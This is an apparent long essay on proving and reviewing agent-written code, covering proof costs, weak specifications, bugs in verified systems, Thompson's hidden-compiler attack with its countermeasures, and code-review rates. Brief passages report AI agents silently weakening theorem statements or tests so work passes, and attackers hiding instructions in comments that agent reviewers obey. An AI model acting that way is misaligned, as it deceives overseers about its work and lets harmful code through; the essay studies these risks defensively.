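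This result is probably consistent with the failures in Vero, because the tasks are difficult in different ways. An interpreter handles many separate kinds of instruction, so agents can often prove the handling of one kind at a time. Protocols and distributed systems have fewer natural divisions, and they are common in the infrastructure that people most want to make safe.

### What does a proof cost now?

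The proofs have become longer even as the human effort has fallen.

| Project | Property | Lines of proof and related definitions |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | the kernel does what its specification says | 200,000 |
| CompCert, 2009 | compiled programs behave like their source | 42,000, including the compiler |
| Anthropic and Theorem, 2026 | no crashes from 239 entry points | about 180 million |
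| Signal, 2026 | secrecy and authentication | about 6.5 million |
| CPython, 2026 | various properties of a copy in Lean | 613,318, including the copy |

Length was a fair measure of effort when people wrote every line, but agents have little reason to be brief. The counts are also uncertain. Keles writes that Claude produced a billion lines for the Anthropic project, while OpenNET gives 180 million. Money and time would be more useful measures. *please measure verification burden* asks researchers to publish what an agent spends writing a program that passes basic tests, what it then spends on the proof (including failed attempts), and the ratio between the two.

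Checking seL4 took about 10 times as much of people's time as writing it. If checking also cost 10 times as much as writing in the earlier estimate for replacing 100 million lines of old code, the total would be about $339 million, more than three times the budget that Bradley and Sastry proposed. If agents brought the ratio down to 2, the total would be about $92 million, just within the budget. How much software can be proved correct will also depend on what a team wants to prove, since ruling out crashes is usually much easier than proving that every answer is right.

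A proof also has to be maintained, because it covers only one version of a program. A proof about compiled code may need repairs even when only the compiler has changed. The seL4 team had to structure its proofs carefully so that it could adapt them to new code, and Langley expects agents to make this less necessary. Some early support for that comes from Microsoft, which is rewriting its main cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust and proving it correct in Lean. Slides from the prover's website, Lean (2026), report that the proofs adapt as engineers add optimisations for particular processors, and quote SymCrypt's Son Ho: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." But cryptographic code changes slowly. A payment service that agents modify every hour would need new proofs every hour, whereas the Anthropic project took weeks.

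### Will ordinary software follow?

Keles thinks Kleppmann's prediction came true in less than a year. The number of verification startups has risen sharply, and leading developers at several AI companies now discuss proofs in public. Security is another reason to invest in proofs. Anthropic argues that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the usual defences are no longer enough, and a proof that a file reader can't overrun its memory protects it from an entire class of attack. Amazon already runs a verified component in one of its cloud services, where it adds random noise to protect people's privacy. According to the Lean slides, this component is more than twice as fast as a popular unverified library in one common case, so verified code doesn't have to be slow.

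The sceptics mostly accept that agents can write proofs. Hansen (2026), in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, argues that this will make little difference unless working engineers know that verified code is possible and are comfortable enough with it to ask their agents for it. The tools would also have to cover everything from web browsers to small embedded devices, and Hansen thinks existing ones are too hard to use and understand. Proofs about compiled code partly address this difficulty, because a library's users can benefit without learning Rocq. But somebody still has to decide what to prove, and programmers who have never seen a postcondition will struggle to recognise when one is wrong.

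Another objection is cost, and even Nethermind, a company that sells verification, raises it. Its *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* calls the method uneconomical in most contexts and recommends it mainly for infrastructure, where a single fault can harm every system that depends on it. This objection weakens every year as proofs get cheaper. Cheaper proofs don't address Keles's objection that the software nearest to its users often has no general definition of correctness. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, whose function an engineer can specify exactly, and a user interface to the car's seat, whose comfort no formula can define.

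Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a web application written entirely in Lean. It is a version of RealWorld, a standard example of a blogging site that programmers use to compare tools. The application passes the official tests, and Lean checks a few proofs each time the code builds. But most of the work was ordinary engineering, and the developer concludes that only part of such an application can be correct by construction.

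Agents could similarly prove that no borrower at the library pays more than ten dollars for a book, that the card search always gives the right answer and that no request crashes the server. The staff would still have to judge whether the catalogue recommends good books. Much of the rest of the software, such as the code that handles reservations and renewals, can be proved correct once somebody states the rules exactly.

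Much of the human work now goes into checking definitions and statements. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the cryptography company Succinct had Claude formalise a proof from a research paper. People spent most of their time on the definitions and statements, which needed careful review over dozens of iterations. A full cryptographic protocol can require someone to check a thousand lines of Lean, but the team still found this much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand.

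## What does a proof of correctness leave unproved?

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the right one to prove. A verified program can fail because its specification requires too little or the wrong thing. It can also fail because the real machine behaves differently from the one modeled in the proof.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

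Suppose the library wants a program that sorts a list of fees, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no fees out of order. Adding requirements one at a time rules out some useless programs but still allows others. The following examples show what such programs could return for fees of 3, 1 and 3 dollars.

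| The specification requires | A program that meets it | Output |
|---|---|---|
| ascending order | returns nothing | an empty list |
| ascending order and the same length as the input | returns only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| the same, using only values from the input | repeats the smallest fee | 1, 1, 1 |
| ascending order, with each value as often as in the input | has to sort the fees | 1, 3, 3 |

The last version allows only one output for any list of numbers. If each fee came with a borrower's name, someone would still have to decide how to order two borrowers who both owe three dollars.

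Even this specification doesn't mention time or side effects. The program could take a year, or email the list to a stranger, and the proof would still hold. Adding formulas to the specification can fix some of these omissions. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026), which proposes building software around specifications, gives the example of a search through *N* entries that must take at most 4 × log₂(*N*) steps. For a million suspended library cards, this limit is about 80 steps, which would rule out a program that looks at every card in turn. Some kinds of secrecy can also be stated precisely, as the proofs about Signal show, but ease of use can't.

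A specification with contradictory preconditions is worse than a weak one, because any program can meet it. Suppose one precondition says that the list of suspended cards contains at least one card, and another, left over from the library's opening day, says that the list is empty. No list satisfies both, so the proof covers no cases and every program passes. A contradiction in the postcondition is less dangerous, because no useful program can pass and someone will look for the reason.

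### Where the bugs were in verified systems

A good specification helps only if the rest of the trusted base is also right. The trusted base is everything the proof doesn't cover but that must be right for the proof to apply to the running system. It includes the specification, the proof checker and the mathematical model of the machine, and usually the compiler, libraries, operating system and hardware.

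Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three are distributed systems that keep the same data on several machines, so that the service can continue when one fails. The machines follow a protocol, a set of rules that keeps their copies consistent even if messages arrive late or machines crash. Protocols are notoriously hard to implement correctly, but the developers of all three systems had proved that their implementations were correct.

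The researchers found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols, although they had looked for protocol bugs for more than eight months.

| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | a server erased its old saved data before safely writing the new data, so a crash in between lost both |
| specifications | 2 | a server could carry out a repeated request twice and still meet the specification |
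| verification tools | 3 | a tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

The connecting code and the other parts that contained bugs typically total only a few hundred lines. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang. Many came from assumptions in the proof that did not hold in practice. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A single lost message could keep users of one server from ever seeing an update.

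One of Verdi's bugs was in code that a tool had generated from the proved part. When a machine fell behind, another used this code to list the requests the first had missed. A mathematical list can have any length, but on a real computer each entry used some of a limited area of memory. Once a machine was more than 500,000 requests behind, the one listing its missed requests ran out of this memory and crashed. The proof of the binary search that failed on very long lists also ignored a limit of the real machine.

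The bug in IronFleet's tools is the most alarming because it could make a false proof look valid. The build tool stopped reading at a line that showed no errors and missed the next line, which showed that the prover had failed. It would then accept any program. The prover that came with IronFleet couldn't start because its supporting files were for a different kind of processor, so a new user could easily have run into this bug. A simple precaution is to give the tools a false statement occasionally and check that they reject it.

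Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems to see whether they had protocol bugs. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals with those for verified systems, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. Still, a long search that finds no protocol bugs in verified systems is fairly good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts they covered.

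An earlier study of compilers found the same pattern. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs with only one correct result each. They compiled every program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

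CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, also had bugs at first that the proof didn't rule out. Six were mistranslations by its front end, which reads the source code and which the proof didn't cover. In one case, the compiled program evaluated a comparison to 0 instead of 1. Two more bugs came from the model of the processor, which left out a 16-bit limit on a number's size in one instruction. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to more of the front end.

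The proved part of CompCert did much better. Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stages, where most optimisation happens, of every other compiler they tested, but found none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no mistranslations. These results cover only part of the language, because Csmith didn't generate programs with text strings or fractional numbers, among other things.

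Fonseca and colleagues convincingly explain why proved parts have so few bugs. A bug can survive in one only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains a matching mistake that lets it through. People seldom make matching mistakes by accident. An agent that writes both the code and the specification might make them more often, just as its tests can repeat a misreading in its code.

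Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* says that proving a system correct becomes "the last patch you need" against entire classes of attack. That is plausible for attacks that target the proved part and that the specification rules out. But the developers of CompCert and Verdi still had to patch code that their proofs did not cover.

The 2026 proofs about compiled code depend on a model of the processor rather than on a compiler, and people can test that model. Hickey describes how the developers of a Lean model of x86 processors compared it with an older model and used real chips to check the cases that the comparison couldn't settle.

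### A compiler that hides its own changes

Most proofs about source code still assume an honest compiler. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how badly that assumption can fail. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a way to hide a secret password in the program that logs users in:

1. Thompson changed the source code of the C compiler so that it recognised the login program and added the secret password while compiling it.
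2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so Thompson added a second change. The compiler now also recognised its own source code and inserted both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself.
3. Thompson compiled this source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source.

After that, the source code of both programs looks harmless. But every new compiler is compiled with an old one that contains the changes, so the changes remain in the compiled code indefinitely.

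Compilers pass on harmless information in the same way. In C, `\v` stands for the vertical tab character. Somebody once had to put the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source. After compiling that version, they could replace the number with `\v` in the source, because the compiled compiler already contained the value.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The same trick would work in other programs that process code, and even in the instructions built into a processor, where it would be harder to find.

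*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that Thompson built the corrupted compiler but never released it. A mistake made the compiler one byte longer every time it compiled itself, and it eventually stopped working. Criminals have since attacked programmers' tools in simpler ways. In 2015, developers who had downloaded a counterfeit copy of Apple's Xcode tools unknowingly put malicious code into their iPhone apps. One security company estimated that this affected more than 4,000 apps.

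A proof about the login program's source code would miss the secret password, but a proof about the compiled program could expose it if the specification requires that only the user's own password works. The proof checker is also a compiled program, though, so a corrupted compiler could in principle recognise it and make it accept a false proof.

### Compiling the compiler twice

David Wheeler developed a reply to Thompson's attack, called diverse double-compiling, from an idea by Henry Spencer. It uses a second compiler to check the first. Call the suspect compiler A and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, where A was built from its own source code, the method works like this:

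1. Compile A's source with A itself, and make sure that the result is identical to A. If it isn't, some setting or tool differs from the original build, and the later comparison would be meaningless.
2. Compile A's source with T, and call the result B. B's instructions will usually differ from A's, because T translates C in its own way. But B should do what A's source code says.
3. Compile A's source with B, and call the result C.
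4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A matches its source code, A and B are two translations of the same source. They may run at different speeds, but they must produce the same output from the same input. A compiled its own source into a copy of A in step 1, so B must do the same, and its output, C, will be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's changes and T doesn't, C will lack them and the comparison will fail.

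The method assumes that T, the computer it runs on and the program that compares the files contain nothing that would affect this test, although T could be malicious in other ways. T must also correctly compile the language A's source is written in, and A must always produce the same output from the same input. Wheeler argues that the first assumption is reasonable because an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose T after the attack. A defender who is still worried can repeat the test with a third compiler.

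A successful test shows only that the compiled compiler matches its source. Someone must still check that the source is harmless, but source code is much easier to read than compiled code.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one deliberately corrupted compiler. Others have applied it to GNU Mes, a small compiler used as a starting point for building a whole operating system from source. They built it on three versions of Linux with three versions of GCC and got identical results. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the three GCC versions and the systems they ran on have so much in common.

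Agents could make it much cheaper to get a truly different second compiler to serve as T. T can be slow and needs to compile only one program. Carlini's agents wrote a C compiler for less than $20,000, but it is written in Rust, so a defender who used it as T would also have to trust the Rust compiler that built it.

### Rebuilding the same file

Most people download compiled programs and trust that they came from the published source code. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Developers have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as the time of compilation. Independent people can then rebuild the program and compare the results, which would expose tampering with the official build machine. Attackers tampered with a build in this way at the software company SolarWinds, in an intrusion discovered in 2020.

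Reproducible builds are becoming normal in at least one major system, Debian, a version of Linux assembled from tens of thousands of packages. While its developers were preparing Debian 13, van Baal-Ilić reported that over 95 per cent of it was reproducible on the most common kind of PC processor. Debian 14 requires reproducibility, as Rudra (2026) reports in *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*. Since 9 May 2026, Debian has barred new packages from its testing version if others can't rebuild them exactly. The rule also blocks updates that make an existing package unreproducible, though the release team expects to grant some exceptions, according to Gevers (2026) in *Re: bits from the release team*.

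Reproducible builds let people connect a proof about source code to the program they run. They don't defeat Thompson's attack by themselves, because everyone who rebuilds a program with the same corrupted compiler gets the same corrupted file. Diverse double-compiling can detect the attack, but it needs reproducible builds because its last step compares files bit by bit.

### Can 25 lines replace 5,000?

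Hickey proposes that engineers review formal specifications instead of code. An engineer would read a specification of perhaps 25 lines rather than the 5,000 lines of code an agent wrote, and a proof checker would verify that the code meets the specification.

This works best when a short rule completely describes the result, as with sorting or with saving and loading a file. "Loading a saved file gives back the original" fits on one line, even if the code has to handle hundreds of details of the format.

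Hickey's main example is a router, a program that receives messages and forwards those whose senders have permission. Its three main specifications fit in a small table. The first requires that the program can correctly read any message in the right format. The second requires that the router forward a message only if the sender has permission for the message's topic. The third limits how many messages a sender can send, and how much time and memory the router can use.

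A router that never forwards anything meets all three rules. An engineer who read them quickly might well not notice this, because each rule sounds sensible. Hickey's proposal would rule out such a router, because it also requires a proof that at least one message gets through. But a router could forward one particular message, drop all the others and still pass that check.

Short specifications also depend on definitions elsewhere. The permission rule refers to a message's topic, which is defined separately as starting at byte 8. If the topic actually starts at byte 12, the router will check permission using the wrong bytes and the proof will still succeed. The reader has to check these definitions too, which is partly why people have to trust about 26,000 lines for the Signal proofs.

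Hickey's 25 lines of specification for 5,000 lines of code would be a ratio of 200 lines of code to each line of specification. In Ironclad Apps, a set of verified programs from 2014, the ratio was only about two to one. At 200 to one, a million-line system would have 5,000 lines of specification, which someone could read in 12.5 hours at 400 lines an hour. At two to one, it would have 500,000 lines, which would take about 31 weeks of full-time reading at the same speed.

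Infrastructure software probably falls between these figures, and a payment or billing system may be close to the second. Much of the code in such systems consists of rules and exceptions, like the library's free week in December. The specification has to include every exception too, so it can't be much shorter than the list of them. Reviewing it is still worthwhile, because reviewers don't have to work out how the code runs, but it's no longer quick.

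Engineers may also misread formal specifications. Hickey has planned an experiment in which software engineers and language models answer questions about five specifications. Some questions will have no answer in the specification, and one specification will contain a deliberate mistake, to catch readers who rely on what they expect to see. The experiment hasn't started, so Hickey's figure for the reduction in human review, more than 90 per cent, is only an estimate.

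### Testing the specification itself

People can test a specification before relying on it, much as they test a program. The simplest test uses examples. For fees of 3, 1 and 3 dollars, a sorting specification should accept 1, 3, 3 as output and reject an empty list. In Hickey's proposal, a separate agent writes examples from the original request in plain language, then has to prove that the specification gives the same answers. For the router, an example in which an authorised sender's message must get through would rule out many of the useless versions.

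Mutation testing works on specifications too. If the proof still succeeds after someone deliberately breaks the program, the specification doesn't require whatever they broke. Fonseca and colleagues switched off IronFleet's protection against repeated requests by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. At the library, a fault like this could let one payment reduce a borrower's debt twice. IronFleet's developers had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they were proving, but they had added a comment to warn others.

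The researchers then built a tool that disables random pieces of code and reruns the verifier. On three of IronFleet's functions, removing the protection without breaking the proof took an average of 18 attempts for one, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third. That would have taken a lot of time when an engineer had to guide the search, but agents could do much of it overnight.

Another way to test a specification is to prove what follows from it. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter, which should go up by one with each request. They proved that the combined specification allowed the counter to reach any value after a single request. A reader can see that this is wrong without understanding the whole specification.

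These tests matter more when agents write the specifications. A verification researcher got a 7,800-line compiler proof from an agent in about four days. The researcher's paper, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), warns that models can "silently weaken theorem statements" to make them easier to prove. Rules against changing the statement, such as VeruSAGE's, don't help if the specification was already wrong when the agent started.

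Agents can write specifications fairly cheaply, at least for small programs. Hickey reports an experiment in which agents built five components in Rust, which were then checked with hidden tests. When the agent also specified and verified its own code, the work cost at most 2.9 times as much as writing the code alone, and less than 1.4 times as much for three of the components. The experiment used one model and three runs per condition. The costs cover only the agents' work, not the time people would need to find out whether the specifications were the right ones.

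A second specification can reduce that time. Suppose two agents separately turn the library's rule about the ten-dollar limit into a formula, and a prover tries to show that the formulas always agree. If one agent applied the limit to each book and the other to each visit, the proof will fail, and the tool may give an example, such as a borrower who returns three books 60 days late. The librarian then only has to say whether the borrower owes $30 or $10. As with N-version programming, comparing the two versions can't catch a mistake that both agents make.

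## How much agent-written code can people review?

Most agent-written code has no formal specification or proof. It arrives as a pull request that someone is supposed to read, and how many faults the reviewer finds depends a lot on how fast they read.

### Six faults an hour

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) examines two data sets, of 371 and 246 programs, in which programmers had reviewed their own code. Those who read 200 lines an hour or fewer found more than half of the faults. Reading speed still mattered after the study adjusted for differences in ability.

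*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) has similar data from companies whose developers logged their hours and the faults they removed.

| Projects | Who read the code | Lines an hour | Share of remaining faults removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in avionics | its author | 709 | 14 per cent |
| 5 in avionics | colleagues | 214 | 68 per cent |
| 16 in business software | its author | 332 | 25 per cent |
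| 16 in business software | colleagues | 64 | 65 per cent |

Authors and their colleagues differ in more than reading speed, because authors easily overlook their own mistakes. The avionics authors did even worse than the table suggests, since an automatic checking tool accounts for all of their 14 per cent. The colleagues in business software read less than a third as fast as those in avionics but removed about the same share of mistakes, so reading at far below 200 lines an hour may bring little benefit.

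*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), which takes its rules from research on code, cites measurements that Russell published in 1991. Inspectors found errors in 3.7 per cent of lines when they read 150 lines an hour, 1.5 per cent at 450 and 0.8 per cent at 750. That works out to 5.6, 6.8 and 6.0 errors an hour, so inspectors who read faster covered more code but found about the same number of errors an hour.

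Smart Bear, which sells code review software, studied 2,500 reviews at Cisco and likewise found a fairly steady rate of about 15 faults an hour. Conley, who blogged about the study, was bothered by the steadiness, because the rate ought to depend on the code and the reviewer's experience. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, a summary of the study on AgileConnection, recommends reading at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It concludes that a reviewer who reads more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

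The Rust version of GitHub's Copilot runtime has about 800,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, reading it once would take about 2,700 hours, or 67 weeks of full-time work. If attention fades after 90 minutes, nobody could keep that up, and with two 90-minute sessions every working day the job would take nearly three and a half years. The median developer in Dorner and colleagues' survey, who spends three hours a week on review, would need 17 years. These estimates hold only if the code doesn't change in the meantime. Bun's agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute at their fastest, so a person would need more than four hours to read one minute's output.

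### Merged within six minutes

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a startup where three engineers merged 786 pull requests in twelve weeks, 84 per cent of them involving agents. It also cites a report by Anthropic that the company merges over 30,000 changes a day. Reviewing each of those for just ten minutes would take 625 people working eight hours a day.

Public projects provide better data on what happens to agents' changes, though mostly for the agents of 2025. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 220,612 pull requests in 489 Python projects, with data up to November 2025. Agents wrote 9,428 of them. The projects merged 77 per cent of the agents' pull requests and about 85 per cent of people's. After the researchers adjusted for differences between projects, the estimated chance of a merge ranged from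 43 per cent for Devin to 84 per cent for Claude Code.

In the sample described in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7 per cent of the agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Six minutes is long enough to read about 30 lines. Pull requests that received a review or a comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. Some developers may have read the code before they opened the pull request, which these figures would not show.

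*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. AI tools alone reviewed another 23 per cent, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16 per cent. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, at least one person reviewed 30 per cent of the agents' and 31 per cent of the people's. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' code were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix or rerun something, compared with 2 per cent on people's code.

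Human review of agents' code has since become more common. Agarwal and colleagues found that, across 2,860 public projects, the share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 12 per cent in February 2026. The share for people's code was about 14 per cent. The median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

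But the reviewer was often the person who had given the agent the task. Averaged across projects over the whole period, somebody else looked at 25 per cent of agents' merged pull requests, compared with 48 per cent of people's. Whether agents' code gets less independent review therefore depends on whether the person who assigned the task counts as its author or as an independent reviewer.

A recorded approval may not mean that a person read the change. At Manji's company, all 263 changes that people or their agents merged into the main codebase from 3 October had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had personally made some of these decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

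### When the tests pass and the maintainer says no

In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR tested whether maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, would accept code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

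The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR used this as its baseline, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 34/68, or 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests.

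Many of the rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's standards. More seriously, some passed every test but broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem. A team that relied on the tests alone would miss these faults.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Later models are much stronger, though even Claude Fable 5.2 scored just under half on FrontierCode 2.0. The patches were also small. The human-written ones changed about 17 lines on average, so the study shows little about how well people would judge a 6,000-line change.

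The projects had already accepted all of the human patches, but the maintainers approved only 68 per cent of them. Some of this disagreement may be because the problems were old and the usual automatic checks were missing. But it suggests that a single approval is a rather noisy measure of whether code is good.

### Do reviewers trust agents too much?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests over about seven months. They approved 28 per cent of the changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42 per cent in the latest tenth, when they also wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so these reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

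Reviewers may have stopped looking carefully. Yu and colleagues think this explanation fits best because comments fell as approvals rose. But the agents also received updates during those months, and if their code improved, reviewers would have had less to comment on and good reason to approve more of it. The study has no measure of code quality that could distinguish between these explanations. Reviewers' workload may also have mattered, since the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

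A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), tested the more specific prediction that reviewers would start wording their comments more carelessly before approvals rose. Approvals did rise with experience, but the wording did not change as predicted, so the case for habituation is weaker than the first study suggested.

A controlled experiment could show whether reviewers find more or fewer faults when they believe an agent wrote the code. Researchers could plant the same faults in several changes, tell half of the reviewers that an agent wrote the code and the other half that a colleague did, and count the faults each group found. Such experiments on agent-written code are hard to find. A team can run a simple version by occasionally planting a known fault and seeing whether anyone notices. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having somebody else check the work of anyone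 who approves many changes in a row.

### Choosing what to read

If people find about six faults an hour however fast they read, a team with 100 hours for review will find about 600 faults whether it skims 75,000 lines or reads 15,000 closely. The team can still choose which lines to read, and so which faults it is likely to find.

Suppose a team has time to read a tenth of its agents' changes, and reviewers notice two thirds of the dangerous faults in whatever they read. If the team picks changes at random, it will catch about 7 per cent of all dangerous faults. If it ranks changes by risk and reads the riskiest tenth, and that tenth contains 80 per cent of the dangerous faults, it will catch about 53 per cent. The improvement depends entirely on how accurate the ranking is.

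Some rankings are easy to make. In Bun, for example, a team could start with the 4 per cent of the Rust code in "unsafe" blocks, some 31,000 lines, which one person could read in about 100 hours. This would be a good way to look for memory errors, but it could easily miss other faults, such as the assertion that disappeared from Bun's release versions.

Projects already seem to rank changes informally by how much they need review. Among projects that merge some code unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests got no human review, compared with 41 per cent of changes that reorganised code and 25 per cent of bug fixes. For people's changes, the figure was between 8 and 14 per cent for every type. Skipping the tests is risky when they are the main check on everything else, though it's understandable because a bad test can't crash the product. A reviewer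 who skips them would miss weakened checks like the ones in Anthropic's translated API tests.

### What a sample can miss

Random sampling doesn't need a ranking. Imagine splitting 800,000 lines into 8,000 pieces of 100 lines. A team picks 400 pieces at random, reads them in about 133 hours and finds faults in 40, or 10 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error for a share *p* in a sample of *n* pieces is about

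1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

which here is 3 percentage points. The team can therefore estimate that its reviewers would find faults in 7 to 13 per cent of all the pieces, or between 560 and 1,040 of them. If reviewers overlook a third of the faulty pieces, the real share is nearer 15 per cent. This is very useful for deciding whether to accept the agents' work or send all of it back.

Suppose exactly one piece contains a fault that lets anyone read other customers' records. The chance that this piece is in the sample is 400 in 8,000, or 5 per cent, and a reviewer could still overlook the fault. Doubling the sample would narrow the margin of error to 2 points but raise the chance of including that piece to only 10 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of including it, the team would have to read 760,000 lines.

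Reviewing a sample of the code can show how common ordinary faults are, but it is unlikely to catch a rare disastrous one. A team could read all the code that controls access to records and sample the rest. The sample would also show whether the team had ranked the code well by risk, because serious faults should seldom turn up in code it considered safe.

### Reading around the code

Reviewers can also save time by reading only interfaces, the parts of the code that show what each component accepts and returns. For the late fee, the interface is a single line showing that the function takes two dates, perhaps with a comment that the fee will be between zero and ten dollars. If one line in twenty belongs to an interface, a person could read all the interfaces in an 800,000-line system in a little over three weeks of full-time reading.

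Reading only the interfaces is a good way to check a system's design. A reader might notice that a late-fee function takes the borrower's home address, which it doesn't need. But they would miss a bug that makes the fee negative, because that bug is in the function's body. Tests or proofs have to establish that the body does what the interface specifies.

Aleti and colleagues propose that developers inspect evidence that a change is reliable instead of inspecting all the code. This evidence could include links from each requirement to the code that meets it, the agent's main decisions and assumptions, and an honest account of what it was unsure about. Review would continue after release, with agents watching the running system for unusual behaviour. No experiment supports the proposal yet, and it depends heavily on who produces the evidence, since a builder's own reports can be as unreliable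 as those on the rebuilt `less`.

In about 15 per cent of the reviews in the Cisco study, the code's author had added notes for the reviewer beforehand, and these reviews found hardly any faults. After examining 300 of them, the researchers concluded that authors had found their own mistakes while writing the notes, rather than that the notes had led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. An agent can write a fluent explanation without rechecking its code, so its notes may not have the same benefit.

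Monitoring a system after release can find faults that no reviewer would spot, but only once they have started to do damage. That delay may be acceptable if the fault sorts a list badly, but not if it sends a payment to the wrong account.

### Was reading every line ever a strong safeguard?

Monperrus argues that it wasn't, and cites a 2015 paper by Microsoft researchers whose title begins "Code reviews do not find bugs". *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that only about 1 per cent of review comments deal with security.

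Some evidence also suggests that lightly reviewed agent code does no worse than people's. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged changes by agents with the same number by people, and found that the agents' changes were no more likely to introduce a bug. However, the study identified bugs by tracing back from later fixes, so it missed any that nobody had fixed yet. The agents may also have had easier tasks.

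The best reply is that these figures describe review as busy teams usually do it. When reviewers on the avionics projects read about 200 lines an hour, they removed 68 per cent of the faults present. Tests of individual components then removed 51 per cent of the remaining faults. Faults found in review took about 8 minutes each to fix, while those found when the whole system was tested took nearly four hours each. Agents have presumably made repairs faster, but slow review clearly had some value on these projects.

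Monperrus acknowledges that having agents review code also creates a new weakness, because an agent may follow instructions in the code that a human reviewer would ignore. An attacker could hide such instructions in a comment or a variable name to get harmful code approved.

People are also good at noticing problems that no automatic check was looking for. The two engineers who reviewed changes at Manji's company said their reviews mattered when they compared a change with something outside the lines it altered. Anthropic's engineers did this when they rejected the copied description of the web search tool. To make that kind of judgement, a reviewer has to know what the rest of the system does and how it is expected to change, and until now people have learned much of that by writing and reading the code.

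## What happens to people's understanding when agents build and maintain the code?

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argues that this knowledge is the main product of programming, and that the code and documents are secondary. He calls it a theory, using the term in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory of something can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

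A programmer who has the theory of the library's fee system can explain which of the library's activities each piece of code handles and why it is written that way. They also know how to fit in something new. If the library starts lending laptops, they can tell whether a laptop is enough like a book to share the late-fee function. Naur thinks nobody can fully write down this last ability, because it depends on seeing that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and people can't reduce such resemblances to rules any more than they can for faces or tunes.

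### Two programs and the people who knew them

In Naur's first case, a second group of programmers wanted to extend a compiler to a slightly larger language on a different computer. They had the annotated source code and long written discussions of the design, but several of their main proposals made no use of facilities that the documents discussed at length, and would have added patches that ruined the compiler's simple structure. The original group spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over without the original group's advice. After about ten years the old structure was still visible, but many kinds of additions had made it useless.

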